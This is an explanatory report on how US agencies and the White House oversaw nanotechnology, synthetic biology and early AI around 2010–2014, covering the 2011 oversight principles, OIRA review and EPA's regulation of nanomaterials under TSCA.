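# Government oversight of advanced AI, nanotechnology and other emerging technologies in the early 2010s

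## The technologies, the period and the tools governments had

In the early 2010s the United States and its allies were spending billions on nanotechnology, synthetic biology and robotics, and were still deciding how much of that work to regulate. Between about 2010 and 2014, they had partial oversight of nanomaterials (materials manufactured at a scale of billionths of a metre) and of research on dangerous pathogens. They oversaw particular uses of automated systems, such as in cars on public roads, weapons and financial trading, but not the underlying research. They had no oversight of research on human-level AI, meaning AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks.

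Oversight is broader than regulation. Davies (2009), in *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology*, defined it as obtaining information about risks and acting on it to prevent damage to health and the environment. By that definition, an agency that studies a product and decides to leave it alone has still exercised oversight. Davies was concerned with damage from materials, but the same two steps apply to self-driving cars and share-trading programs. He knew the American system from the inside, having co-written the plan that created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 and drafted the original version of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the 1976 law on industrial chemicals. He was also arguing that technology had outrun the law, a claim known as the pacing problem, and that the country needed a new federal department. His rating of the existing agencies as "very weak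 to useless" is best read with that argument in mind.

### Nanotechnology and synthetic biology

US officials grouped the new fields under the label "emerging technologies". In March 2011 the White House issued *Principles for Regulation and Oversight of Emerging Technologies* (Holdren, Sunstein and Siddiqui, 2011), which gave nanotechnology, synthetic biology and genetic engineering as examples but did not mention AI.

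Nanotechnology attracted the most attention. Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for research on it between fiscal years 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Strategic Plan* (2011) officially defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where unusual properties make new applications possible. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.

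A nanomaterial can behave quite differently from the same substance in its ordinary form. Davies gives the example of aluminium, which is safe in a can but explosive enough for bombs at the nanoscale. Chemical and biological reactions happen at surfaces, and very small particles have far more surface area for their mass. They can also reach parts of the body that larger particles cannot. A regulator may therefore learn little about a nanomaterial from a safety test on the ordinary substance. These differences do not in themselves make a nanomaterial harmful, and in 2009 Davies found no documented case of harm attributable specifically to one.

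Products containing these materials were already on sale. A research project at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington listed more than 1,000 such products in 2009, nearly five times as many as in 2006. The figures appear in *Nanotechnology* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Sunscreens contained nanoscale titanium dioxide to block ultraviolet light, and some washing machines had a coating of silver nanoparticles.

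Molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable machines, did not exist. It was easy to confuse with existing nanotechnology because both went by that name, and because industry already relied on self-assembly, in which molecules settle into a pattern without anyone placing them, as water does when it freezes. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review ordered by Congress, distinguished self-assembly from molecular manufacturing. The council found self-assembly feasible for making materials and simple devices, since manufacturers were using it every day.

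Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, which makes very complex objects hard to build this way. Suppose each joint between two parts has a small, independent chance *p* of failing. An object with *n* joints then comes out perfect with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of one in a million, an object with a million joints comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million joints about once in 22,000 attempts. Proponents of molecular manufacturing wanted machines that would move each molecule into position with very few errors. The council accepted that their calculations used sound science, but such machines would need tools that nobody had yet built. It concluded that no one could reliably predict the machines' speed, error rate or efficiency.

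Forecasts for the more advanced kinds of nanotechnology differed by decades. James Tour, a chemist at Rice University, expected "passive" uses, such as carbon nanotubes mixed into rubber to toughen it, to reach the market within five years. He thought "active" devices, in which the nanoscale part does something elaborate, would take 15 to 50 years or more. Mihail Roco, one of the main people behind the federal nanotechnology programme, thought that even the most advanced systems would begin to reach the market by 2015 or 2020. Davies suspected that Roco was too optimistic. Federal money went to the near-term work. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, complained that virtually all of it had gone to "mundane" nanoscale research, although members of Congress had talked of building things atom by atom.

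Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, often from manufactured DNA. By 2009 it already overlapped with nanotechnology. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Angela Belcher's group had engineered viruses that coat themselves in iron phosphate and attach to carbon nanotubes, forming one electrode of a battery. Such a product is hard to classify under laws that each cover one kind of product. Biology also raised the worry, mostly absent with nanomaterials, that published results can themselves be dangerous. Officials used the term "dual-use research of concern" for life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

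### Artificial intelligence as officials saw it

AI systems from 2010 to 2014 were narrow, in that each did one kind of task, such as recognising images, steering a car or placing trades. Government advisers treated AI as a branch of computing that needed funds. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside scientists and executives, reviewed federal computing research in 2010. According to the Computing Research Association's *PCAST Finds IT R&D Critical to U.S. Competitiveness* (2011), the council asked for more investment in areas including robotics and large-scale data analysis based on machine learning. PCAST's follow-up, *Designing a Digital Future* (2013), listed big data, health computing, cybersecurity and computing that interacts with the physical world as continuing priorities, but did not list AI. The council warned strongly of one hazard,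 the loss of privacy, and noted that no agency had primary responsibility for research on it.

Human-level AI had only a marginal place in official documents. Congress mentioned AI beyond human level in the nanotechnology act of 2003, codified as the chapter *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2011) of the United States Code. The act required the federal nanotechnology programme to ensure that people developing nanotechnology considered societal concerns, including its possible use in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause treated superhuman AI as a possible by-product of nanotechnology and gave no agency any power over AI research done on ordinary computers. Davies also mentioned machines many times more intelligent than people, but expressly declined to propose any oversight for them.

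The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal research for the White House, chartered its subcommittee on machine learning and AI only in May 2016. Officials wrote in the report that followed, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. That forecast now looks wrong, but it is a fair guide to what officials a few years earlier thought they needed to plan for.

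### The main bodies

In the United States, EPA regulated industrial chemicals, pesticides, pollution and waste. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversaw drugs, medical devices and food additives. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advised the President on science policy and research budgets but had no regulatory role. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the President's budget office, reviewed important draft regulations before agencies could issue them. GAO could tell Congress where agencies were falling short but could not give them orders.

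The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) began in 2001 and by 2011 coordinated the work of 25 agencies, 15 of which had research budgets in nanotechnology. It had no funds or regulatory power of its own. EPA and FDA were members but kept their own powers.

In the European Union, the European Commission proposed legislation, the European Chemicals Agency ran the chemicals regulation REACH, and the European Medicines Agency assessed many new drugs. In Britain, then an EU member, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs handled environmental risks, the Health and Safety Executive oversaw workplaces, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulated drugs and medical devices.

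### The kinds of tool

Governments could step in at several points between the laboratory and the customer:

- Research funding conditions: the funder attaches duties to its money. Under the 2003 act, federally funded nanotechnology centres had to include work on societal, ethical and environmental concerns.
- Notice before manufacture: a company tells the regulator before it makes something new. EPA generally required a "premanufacture notice" for any chemical missing from its inventory, such as the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes.
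- Approval before sale: the product stays off the market until the regulator agrees. No company could lawfully sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA had registered it.
- Rules on use: the regulator limits how companies make or use a product. In 2008, GAO reported, EPA put one manufacturer of carbon nanotubes under orders to control exposure and releases. A "significant new use rule" (SNUR) goes wider, and makes any company notify EPA before it puts a listed chemical to a specified new use.
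- Export control: the exporter needs a licence to send listed goods or know-how abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, also an NNI member, licensed exports of certain pathogens.
- Voluntary reporting: the regulator asks for information and companies choose whether to answer. The United States, Britain and Australia all tried this with nanomaterials, and all received limited replies.
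- Guidance: officials advise without binding anyone outside government, as the White House did in its 2011 principles.

The choice of tool matters most when nobody yet knows whether a product is safe. A company that needs approval before sale must first produce evidence of safety. Under TSCA before Congress overhauled it in 2016, a company that had given notice could go ahead unless EPA found grounds to intervene, so missing evidence worked in the manufacturer's favour. REACH put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but many of its duties depended on how much of a substance a company produced, which is a poor measure for materials that can matter in very small amounts. Funding conditions can apply to research earlier than any product law, but they bind only those who accept the funding.

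### Authority, information and capacity

Whichever tool a government picks, an agency needs legal authority to use it, information about the risk, and the capacity (staff, money and equipment) to make a decision using both. An agency can have one of these without the others. Davies thought that FDA had all the authority it needed over nanotechnology in drugs and medical devices, but he said in remarks published by the Wilson Center that most of the relevant federal programmes lacked resources. In 2007 a subcommittee of FDA's science board had concluded that the agency could not fulfil its mission because its scientific base had eroded.

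The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which handles consumer goods that no other agency covers, was worse off. It was responsible for more than half the products on the Wilson Center's list, but by 2009 it had spent $20,000 on nanotechnology, for a literature search. For fiscal year 2008, Congress had authorised $476 million in the 2003 act for nanotechnology work at the National Science Foundation and $6.8 million at EPA, less than 1% of the total for the five agencies listed. These were ceilings for research programmes, and EPA could spend other money on regulation, but they give an idea of Congress's priorities.

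Information was the hardest of the three to obtain. EPA officials told GAO that they could apply an existing air-quality standard for fine particles to nanomaterials, but had no technology for monitoring particles so small. It was unclear what to measure even in the laboratory. Researchers had suggested more than a dozen properties that might make a nanomaterial toxic, including its shape, coating and surface charge. Davies saw a circular problem, because regulators could not tell which data to demand until the science improved, which in turn required data on many particular materials. Publications on the safety of nanomaterials rose from 128 in 2005 to 721 in 2009, but many of the results still could not be compared. Some early studies of carbon nanotubes had not recorded the tubes' length, which researchers later learned may affect the risks they pose.

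## How the White House told agencies to approach new technologies

The White House issued one set of principles for overseeing nanotechnology in 2007 and two sets for new technologies in 2011. None of them placed duties on companies. Agencies still took the 2011 principles seriously because OIRA, one of the three offices that issued them, also reviewed the agencies' draft rules.

### The committee

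The Emerging Technologies Interagency Policy Coordination Committee was operating by March 2011. Three White House offices had created it: the Office of Science and Technology Policy, OIRA, and the Office of the United States Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements. About 20 agencies sent senior officials, according to Evans's White House blog post *Emerging Technologies IPC Has Inaugural Meeting*. The co-chairs were the President's science adviser, John Holdren; the head of OIRA, Cass Sunstein; and the chief agricultural trade negotiator, Islam Siddiqui.

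None of the three ran a health or environmental regulator. Sunstein's office judged whether rules were worth their cost. Siddiqui's office dealt with foreign restrictions on American farm goods, including genetically modified crops. That work may help explain the committee's concern with trade barriers. At the first meeting, the co-chairs favoured oversight that would ensure safety without stifling innovation, stigmatising new technologies or obstructing trade. The March 2011 memorandum repeats those aims in nearly the same words, so the co-chairs had probably settled on them before the agencies began discussing the text.

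### The memorandum of March 2011

On 11 March 2011 the co-chairs sent their principles to the heads of all departments and agencies. Holdren and colleagues asked agencies to follow them "to the extent permitted by law", which meant that a statute with stricter demands took priority. Eight of the principles covered oversight in general:

- Scientific integrity: use the best available evidence, seek adequate information, and keep scientific judgments apart from policy judgments where feasible.
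- Public participation: give outsiders ample chance to contribute, within limits such as national security and business secrets.
- Communication: tell the public about possible benefits as well as risks.
- Benefits and costs: consider what oversight would achieve and what it would cost, and recognise how limited the information may be.
- Flexibility: leave room to adapt as evidence arrives.
- Risk assessment and risk management: estimate the danger separately from deciding what to do about it, and keep the response in proportion.
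- Coordination: work with other agencies, the states and affected groups, on ethical as well as safety questions, and respect the limits of each agency's legal powers.
- International cooperation: share data, explain the American approach abroad and help to write international standards.

A ninth heading covered regulation. Agencies were to give fair notice of new rules, promote innovation where possible, and prefer "performance-based" rules, which set a result and let companies choose how to reach it. They were also to make sure a rule's benefits justified its costs.

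The requirement that benefits justify costs was already 17 years old. President Reagan had ordered agencies in 1981 to regulate only if benefits would "outweigh" costs. President Clinton changed the word to "justify" in 1993, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* describes as a noticeably lower threshold. The test was still hard to apply to a technology about which little was known. Suppose a rule requiring companies to report what they make would cost them $10 million, and the reports would let EPA prevent $1 billion of harm if the material proved dangerous. The rule is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%, but before the reports arrive, an agency may have no idea whether the chance is 0.1% or 5%. Holdren and colleagues allowed for uncertainty and for benefits that are hard to express in money, so an agency could still argue for such a rule, but without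 the figures a reviewer would most want.

The co-chairs did not define "stigmatizing". They seem to have feared that rules aimed at a whole technology would lead buyers and foreign governments to think all of its products were dangerous. Michael Fitzpatrick, Sunstein's associate administrator at OIRA, compared nanomaterials to chemicals. Some chemicals are harmful, he told the New Haven Independent for *Small Steps on Nano*, published in June 2011, and the government tries to limit exposure to those without labelling all chemicals as dangerous. The comparison works well for bans and warning labels but less well for reporting requirements, because an agency that wants to find the harmful nanomaterials has to ask about the harmless ones too.

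The co-chairs also advised agencies to "consider the option not to regulate" when they could identify no significant problem arising from a distinctive feature of the technology or its use. This idea was also old. The White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993) had told agencies to weigh "the alternative of not regulating" whenever they considered a rule. The 2011 advice, however, depended on an agency identifying no problem, which could happen simply because it had no data. The memorandum guarded against this by telling agencies to seek adequate information, but it set no deadline or budget for doing so.

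The co-chairs ended their list of example technologies with "among others", a phrase broad enough to include AI even though they did not name it.

### The nanotechnology memorandum and its 2007 predecessor

On 9 June 2011 the same three officials applied the principles to nanotechnology in *Policy Principles for the U.S. Decision-Making Concerning Regulation and Oversight*. They asked agencies to consider whether new properties at the nanoscale changed the risks and benefits of a particular use, and declined to define a nanomaterial by size alone. Kalil wrote in the White House's announcement, *Responsible Realization of Nanotechnology's Full Potential*, that the President's science advisers had recommended much the same.

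The officials wanted regulation to rest on "risk, not merely hazard". A hazard is something that could cause harm, while risk also depends on how likely the harm is. A toxic particle sealed inside a bicycle frame is a hazard, but it poses little risk to the rider. The distinction is sensible, but it means an agency needs more evidence, because it must know about people's exposure to the particle as well as its toxicity.

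The most useful additions concerned information-gathering. Bergeson & Campbell's *White House ETIPC Releases Policy Principles Concerning Regulation and Oversight of Nanotechnology* (2011), a law firm's summary, quotes the officials as calling it "essential" that regulators collect information continually. Some statutes let an agency demand reports only after it has found a risk, so the agency cannot get the data it needs to find one. The officials told agencies in this position to "explore other legally available means" and accepted that the law might eventually need to change. According to Mondaq's *US Government Issues Policy Framework for Regulation of Nanomaterials*, the three offices planned a working group to agree on terminology and give regulators some influence over research.

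The Bush administration had issued its own nanotechnology principles in November 2007, signed by the heads of the science office and the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the President on the environment. Richard Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, attacked them a few months later. According to his *What Was the White House Thinking?*, the principles put potential benefits first, declared existing laws adequate and held that standard risk assessment methods would work for nanomaterials. They also called for rules that were case-by-case, performance-based and worth their cost. Denison thought the main purpose was to put up barriers to oversight, which he found odd because no agency was rushing to regulate.

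Much of this survived into 2011. Officials still relied on existing law, standard risk assessment and weighing costs against benefits. The March memorandum, like the 2007 one, ended with a list of requirements that agencies already had to meet, with web links. The June memorandum went further than its predecessor on information and on the possibility of new laws. The environmental council no longer signed, and the regulatory reviewer and the trade negotiator signed in its place.

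### How a draft rule passed through OIRA

The principles would have had little practical force if agencies could publish rules without White House review. Under Executive Order 12866, most could not. The order exempted independent regulatory agencies, among them the Consumer Product Safety Commission. For the others, including EPA and FDA, a rule passed through these steps:

1. Listing. The agency sent OIRA a list of planned rules and marked those it considered "significant". OIRA had 10 working days to add others. A rule was significant if it was likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, but also if it raised novel legal or policy issues. Even a cheap rule on a new technology could therefore qualify.
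2. Informal review. Some agencies showed OIRA early drafts before submitting them. No deadline applied at this stage.
3. Submission. The agency sent the draft with an explanation of why it was needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For the most expensive rules, it also had to put figures on these where feasible and compare alternatives.
4. Review. An OIRA desk officer examined the draft and consulted budget staff, who had to sign off. OIRA could also circulate it to other agencies and White House offices. The limit was 90 days, which the budget director could extend once by up to 30. The agency head could also request an extension.
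5. Outcome. OIRA cleared the draft, with or without changes, or returned it with a written explanation. Alternatively, the agency withdrew it.
6. Public comment. The agency published the proposed rule and usually gave the public at least 60 days to respond.
7. Second review. The agency revised the rule and sent the final version back to OIRA, which had 45 days if the facts had not materially changed. After clearance, the agency could publish it.

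OIRA could not formally approve or disapprove a rule, and an agency could publish a rule if OIRA did not return it by the deadline. But the Congressional Research Service found that agencies very rarely published a rule that OIRA had returned. Officials also said that OIRA sometimes asked them to withdraw a draft and submit it again, which restarted the review period. An agency head who disagreed with OIRA could appeal to the President, but companies and campaign groups could not.

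A draft could therefore stall before submission, during an extended review, or after a withdrawal, and it could stall in the same ways again before it became final. OIRA's own figures show that in 2010 it cleared about 93% of the rules it reviewed, most of them with changes; agencies withdrew 5.7%, and OIRA returned practically none. These figures understate the obstacles because they omit rules still pending and drafts that agencies never submitted. They also exaggerate OIRA's editing, because any alteration counted as a change, whoever made it. When GAO examined 85 rules in 2003, it found that OIRA had significantly affected more than a third, most often by changing explanatory language.

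President Obama kept this process in place. The White House's *Improving Regulation and Regulatory Review* (2011), or Executive Order 13563, reaffirmed the 1993 order two months before the committee's first memorandum. It asked agencies to put proposed rules and supporting data online, and to plan regular reviews of old rules that they might relax or repeal. It also let them consider values that are hard to measure, such as fairness and human dignity. In February 2025 President Trump amended the 1993 order to extend OIRA review to independent agencies, as shown in the White House's *Regulatory Planning and Review* (2025).

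### Balanced framework or retreat?

Industry lawyers at Bergeson & Campbell called the March 2011 memorandum promising in *Obama Administration sets forth Principles for Regulation and Oversight of Emerging Technologies* (2011), and later judged the June memorandum careful and balanced. Paul Stimers, a lobbyist with nanotechnology clients, told the New Haven Independent that industry did not want a process built around claims of harm. Fitzpatrick defended the government's caution, saying that science always needs time to catch up with a new technology and that officials had to accept some uncertainty in the meantime.

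The lawyers disagreed about how far the June document opened the way to new rules. Bergeson & Campbell saw a break with the government's 1986 policy on biotechnology, which had essentially held that no new laws were needed. John Monica, another industry lawyer, counted nine references to existing regulations being sufficient and thought the White House was repeating this deliberately. Fitzpatrick said the emphasis reflected deference to Congress.

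Some campaign groups saw the March memorandum as a further retreat from regulating nanomaterials, according to trade press reports that Bergeson & Campbell cited. Jaydee Hanson of the International Center for Technology Assessment, an advocacy group, complained mainly of delay, since the group and its allies had asked EPA three years earlier to regulate pesticides containing nanoscale silver. Hanson thought the threat of a lawsuit had helped to prompt the June announcements. He was unimpressed by calls for more evidence, because EPA still lacked enough data to ban asbestos after decades of research. Companies had also long been frustrated by how slowly the government reviewed nanomaterials, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nanogovernance* (2011).

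Supporters could answer that the White House had told agencies to collect more information, and that two of them had started. The Regulatory Review reported that on the day of the June memorandum, EPA asked for comments on how to learn which pesticides contained nanomaterials, and FDA published draft guidance on identifying products that involved nanotechnology. Andrew Maynard, a risk researcher at the University of Michigan who had criticised the 2007 principles, called these an interesting start and said the next year would be the real test.

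A year later, Denison reported hearing from EPA officials that they did not expect the White House to approve any rules on nanoscale pesticides or chemicals, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House Blocking EPA Rules on Nanomaterials, Advocates Say* (2012). Denison understood that some people in the White House thought even a reporting requirement would stigmatise the technology. This account is second-hand, from a critic, and the officials were unnamed, but it is specific and consistent with both the wording of the principles and the long delay to EPA's nanomaterial rule.

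Agencies had required little of nanotechnology companies before 2011, and the June memorandum was more open to new rules than the 2007 principles had been, so "retreat" describes the documents poorly. The critics had a stronger case about the review process. The White House had told agencies to gather information, but its concern about stigma also gave reviewers a reason to object when agencies tried.

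### The committee's later work and federal guidance on AI

The committee was still active in July 2015, when the White House set up a biotechnology working group under it. In *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products*, Holdren, Shelanski and colleagues (2015) told EPA, FDA and the Department of Agriculture to apply the 2011 principles. The group had a year to write a long-term strategy and to update the regulatory framework for the first time since 1992, clarifying which agency was responsible for which products. The agencies also had to commission an outside study of future products at least every five years. These instructions were far more concrete than anything in the 2011 memoranda, and the head of the environmental council again signed. It is unclear what happened to the committee after President Obama left office in January 2017. White House offices had created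 it, so a new administration could let it lapse without announcing it.

In January 2020, the Trump administration published ten draft principles for regulating private companies' use of AI. Six of the headings in GovCIO Media's *White House Issues Guiding Principles for AI* match ones from the March 2011 memorandum: public participation, scientific integrity, risk assessment and management, benefits and costs, flexibility, and coordination between agencies. The other four were public trust, fairness, transparency, and safety and security. The drafters attributed their list to "longstanding federal regulatory principles", so the resemblance may come more from decades of OIRA practice than from the 2011 memorandum.

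The final version, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", as quoted by FEDweek. Agencies had to check whether existing rules were enough before considering new ones, according to Digital Watch's *White House issues Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, told reporters that agencies proposing AI rules would have to show the White House that they had met all ten principles, Federal News Network reported. This was a firmer demand than the co-chairs had made in 2011.

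The budget office issued a memorandum on agencies' own use of AI in March 2024 and replaced it in April 2025, after the change of president. Friedler (2026) traces how the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which put more weight on protecting individuals, influenced the 2024 text. In March 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a national framework for AI that favoured regulation sector by sector under federal leadership. This reliance on existing agencies is close to the 2011 approach. However, Holdren and colleagues had asked agencies to coordinate with the states, while the new framework proposes that federal law override many state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework* (2026).

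## How US law covered nanomaterials

By 2010 Congress had passed no law specifically to regulate nanomaterials, so agencies relied on existing laws for chemicals, pesticides, food, drugs and workplaces. Which law applied depended on what the material was for. A silver coating might be regulated as an ordinary industrial chemical, but if a company wanted to sell it to kill germs, the law treated it as a pesticide and the company needed EPA's approval first.

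TSCA was the broadest of these laws, covering chemicals in general except pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices. A company's duties under it depended mainly on whether EPA considered the chemical new.

### How EPA reviewed a new chemical

EPA kept an inventory of the chemicals that companies made or processed in the United States. About 62,000 of them were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979. A company could generally make anything on the inventory without telling EPA. For a chemical that was not on it, the process that GAO described in 2010 worked like this:

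1. Notice. At least 90 days before starting production, the company sent EPA a premanufacture notice. It did not have to test the chemical first.
2. Review. EPA staff judged how toxic the chemical might be and how much of it people and the environment would encounter. Where they had no test results, they used models that predict a chemical's behaviour from that of similar ones.
3. Decision. If EPA found grounds for concern, it could limit how the company made, used or disposed of the chemical. It sometimes did so through a consent order, in which the company accepted conditions such as giving workers respirators or carrying out tests. Otherwise the company could go ahead.
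4. Extension to other companies. Once production began, the chemical joined the inventory and others could make it too. A consent order bound only the company that signed it, so EPA could follow it with a SNUR. Any company that wanted to depart from the listed conditions then had to give 90 days' notice, and EPA could prohibit or limit the new use before it started.

The review was difficult for nanomaterials because no model could predict their behaviour. Experts told GAO that changing the size of some nanomaterials by 10% might alter their toxicity, so toxicity data on one material might not apply even to a very similar one.

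EPA received more than 90 notices for nanomaterials between 2005 and early 2010. About 20 of these were requests for an exemption from the full review, which companies could seek if they made or released only small amounts of a chemical. The agency allowed exemptions only where companies tightly controlled exposure, according to its web page *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*.

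Carbon nanotubes were the most important test of the process. EPA could not tell from one manufacturer's notices whether its nanotubes would harm people's health, and decided that uncontrolled production might present an unreasonable risk. Its 2008 consent orders therefore required the company to carry out tests and control exposure. The lack of evidence counted against the manufacturer, which was unusual under TSCA.

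In November 2009 EPA proposed two SNURs to apply the same limits to other companies, but it had not completed them when GAO finished its review in May 2010. GAO warned that, until the rules were final, other manufacturers' nanotubes might be reaching the market without review. EPA could reasonably answer that it treated each company's nanotubes as a separate new chemical that needed its own notice, because no company had shown that its nanotubes were chemically identical to another's. EPA had issued both rules by August 2011, according to Bloomberg Law.

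### The molecular identity test

In January 2008, EPA set out how it would decide whether a nanomaterial was a new chemical. A chemical was new only if its "molecular identity" differed from that of everything on the inventory. To judge this, the agency looked at which atoms the substance contained and how they were arranged, and generally ignored the particles' size, shape and reactivity.

Suppose one company makes titanium dioxide particles 200 nanometres across for white paint, and another makes particles 20 nanometres across for a transparent coating. Both products have the formula TiO₂, which is on the inventory, so the second company does not have to notify EPA. But a sphere's surface-to-volume ratio is inversely proportional to its diameter, so the smaller particles have ten times as much surface area per gram.

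Suppose a third company makes fullerenes, which consist only of carbon. Their atoms are arranged differently from those in the forms of carbon already on the inventory, which makes them a different allotrope, so the company must send a notice and wait 90 days. EPA announced in October 2008 that it also considered carbon nanotubes new substances.

EPA's test for a new chemical was simple to apply, but it ignored surface area, which mattered for safety. Studies of mice and rats that inhaled titanium dioxide suggested that surface area was a better measure than mass for comparing the effects of particles of different sizes. A company could increase a material's surface area tenfold without EPA considering it a new chemical.

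The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) did not define molecular identity, so EPA had some room to interpret it differently. Doing so would have faced opposition, since several companies and trade groups later argued that the act applied to chemical substances and not to different sizes of the same substance. In the autumn of 2009 EPA announced that it would reconsider its policy. It then decided to keep its interpretation and issue a significant new use rule (SNUR) that treated the nanoscale version of an existing chemical as a new use. Experts pointed out to GAO that many of these uses were no longer new, because the products were already on sale.

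EPA's routine data collection missed many nanomaterials because companies had to report regularly on a chemical only if they produced more than 25,000 pounds of it. When EPA proposed a separate reporting rule in 2015, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials*, it had reviewed more than 200 nanomaterials, and at least 170 of them had actual or estimated production volumes below 22,000 pounds. GAO recommended that EPA change the routine rule to cover nanomaterials, but EPA had not done so by 2016, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

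### The voluntary programme

EPA first tried to learn about existing nanomaterials through its voluntary Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which ran from January 2008 to December 2009. EPA invited companies to send whatever information they had and encouraged them to sponsor new tests.

Thirty-one companies and associations supplied information on 132 nanomaterials. EPA estimated that these were about 10% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market, which implies a total of roughly 1,300. The estimate was rough because EPA did not know what companies were making, which was why it had started the programme. Many submissions also lacked data on exposure and toxicity, which EPA needed to judge risk.

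Only four companies were willing to help develop test data, according to *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011), a report by the Office of Inspector General, EPA's internal watchdog. (The report gives totals of 29 companies and 123 nanomaterials for the programme, slightly lower than those in EPA's reply and later documents.) EPA concluded that most companies were not inclined to volunteer information. They had little reason to, since taking part drew a regulator's attention to their products, while competitors could stay silent without penalty.

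The programme produced some useful information, and its failure helped EPA argue for compulsory reporting. But EPA began designing it in public meetings in 2005 and 2006, and did not turn to mandatory rules until about four years later.

### Authority without data

EPA's Office of Inspector General published its report on 29 December 2011, after a year of interviews inside and outside the agency. The office concluded that EPA had the legal authority to regulate nanomaterials but lacked the toxicity and exposure data to do so effectively.

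Part of the problem was that EPA depended on manufacturers for information and could easily miss a risk they did not disclose. Companies also marked much of what they sent as confidential, which made it harder for outside experts to check the information and for EPA offices to share it. The official in charge of security for TSCA data estimated that up to 90% of premanufacture notices contained confidentiality claims.

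EPA was also short of money and staff. The office that regulated chemicals and pesticides had the equivalent of about five full-time employees working on nanomaterials, compared with about 35 in the research office. A senior research official told the inspectors that conventional toxicity studies cost about $10 million per chemical and took five years. At that price, testing the 132 nanomaterials from the voluntary programme would have cost about $1.3 billion, more than 70 times the roughly $18 million that EPA received for nanotechnology research in 2010. The agency was trying out a much faster automated system called ToxCast on 50 to 60 nanomaterials. It had also begun requiring companies that gave notice of a new carbon nanotube to send a gram of it for screening.

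The inspectors' only recommendation was that EPA develop a process for sharing information about nanomaterials between its offices. Staff had been relying on personal contacts, which could be lost when someone retired or changed jobs. In 2007 the chemicals office had set up a group to share information, but it disbanded the following year after a few meetings.

EPA accepted the recommendation and planned to carry it out by the end of July 2012, but it objected to the draft report's title, "EPA Cannot Effectively Assess or Manage Nanomaterial Risks". Stephen Owens, the assistant administrator for chemical safety, replied that the title gave a misleading impression of EPA's authority and of the work it was already doing. He suggested a milder title, which the inspectors adopted. Owens also rejected the criticism that EPA was not communicating clearly with the public. The inspectors acknowledged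 the agency's efforts but still thought it should give people a clearer overall message.

The recommendation was sensible but small compared with the problem the inspectors had described. Better sharing would help only once EPA had data to share, and the rules meant to supply that data were already held up at the White House.

### The long delay to the reporting rule

In 2010 EPA told GAO that it would propose three rules under TSCA that December. The first was the SNUR for nanoscale versions of existing chemicals. The second would make manufacturers report what they were making and what they knew about its safety. The third would require companies to test 15 to 20 nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes and nanoscale clays.

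To issue the testing rule, EPA had to find either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and substantial exposure or releases were likely. Possible risk was difficult to show without test results, and materials made in small amounts were unlikely to meet the second condition. A reporting rule was easier to justify because TSCA let EPA ask for any information it might "reasonably require".

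EPA sent drafts of the SNUR and the reporting rule to the White House for review in the autumn of 2010. GAO says EPA sent the SNUR on 19 November, and Bloomberg Law says it sent the reporting rule on 22 November, but EPA told its inspectors that it sent both in October. Reviewers sent comments on the SNUR in May and June 2011, and EPA's last recorded reply was on 21 July. The review was normally limited to 90 days, but officials told GAO in June 2014 that it was still under way, more than three and a half years after it began.

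EPA merged the significant new use rule (SNUR) with the reporting rule and proposed the combined version on 6 April 2015. It held a public meeting that June and extended the comment period in July. The final rule appeared on 12 January 2017, eight days before President Obama left office. It was the first federal environmental regulation with reporting requirements specifically for nanoscale materials, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017). After the change of president, EPA postponed the rule's effective date from May to 14 August 2017.

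The public record of the review includes dates but not the reviewers' objections, though the wording of the proposed rule may hint at them. In the proposal, EPA cited the White House principles of 2011, said several times that it was drawing no conclusion about whether nanomaterials were harmful, and promised not to publish an inventory of them. These assurances fit the White House's concern about stigmatising the technology, but EPA may equally have meant them for industry.

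The SNUR would have let EPA stop or limit a new use before it began, but EPA lost that power in the merger. The final rule, EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), generally required a company to report at least 135 days before making a new nanoscale form of an existing chemical, but did not make the company wait for approval. If EPA saw a danger in the report, it would have to use another part of TSCA to act.

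### What companies had to report

The rule applied to a solid material if particles between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension made up at least 1% of its weight. The material also had to have a "unique and novel" property that depended on its size and was a reason for making it in that form. For example, nanoscale gold can look red or purple, so a company making it for its colour would have to report it. Because of this requirement, companies did not have to report ordinary powders that contained a few tiny particles. But it also meant that the duty to report depended partly on the manufacturer's purpose, which does not affect whether a particle is toxic.

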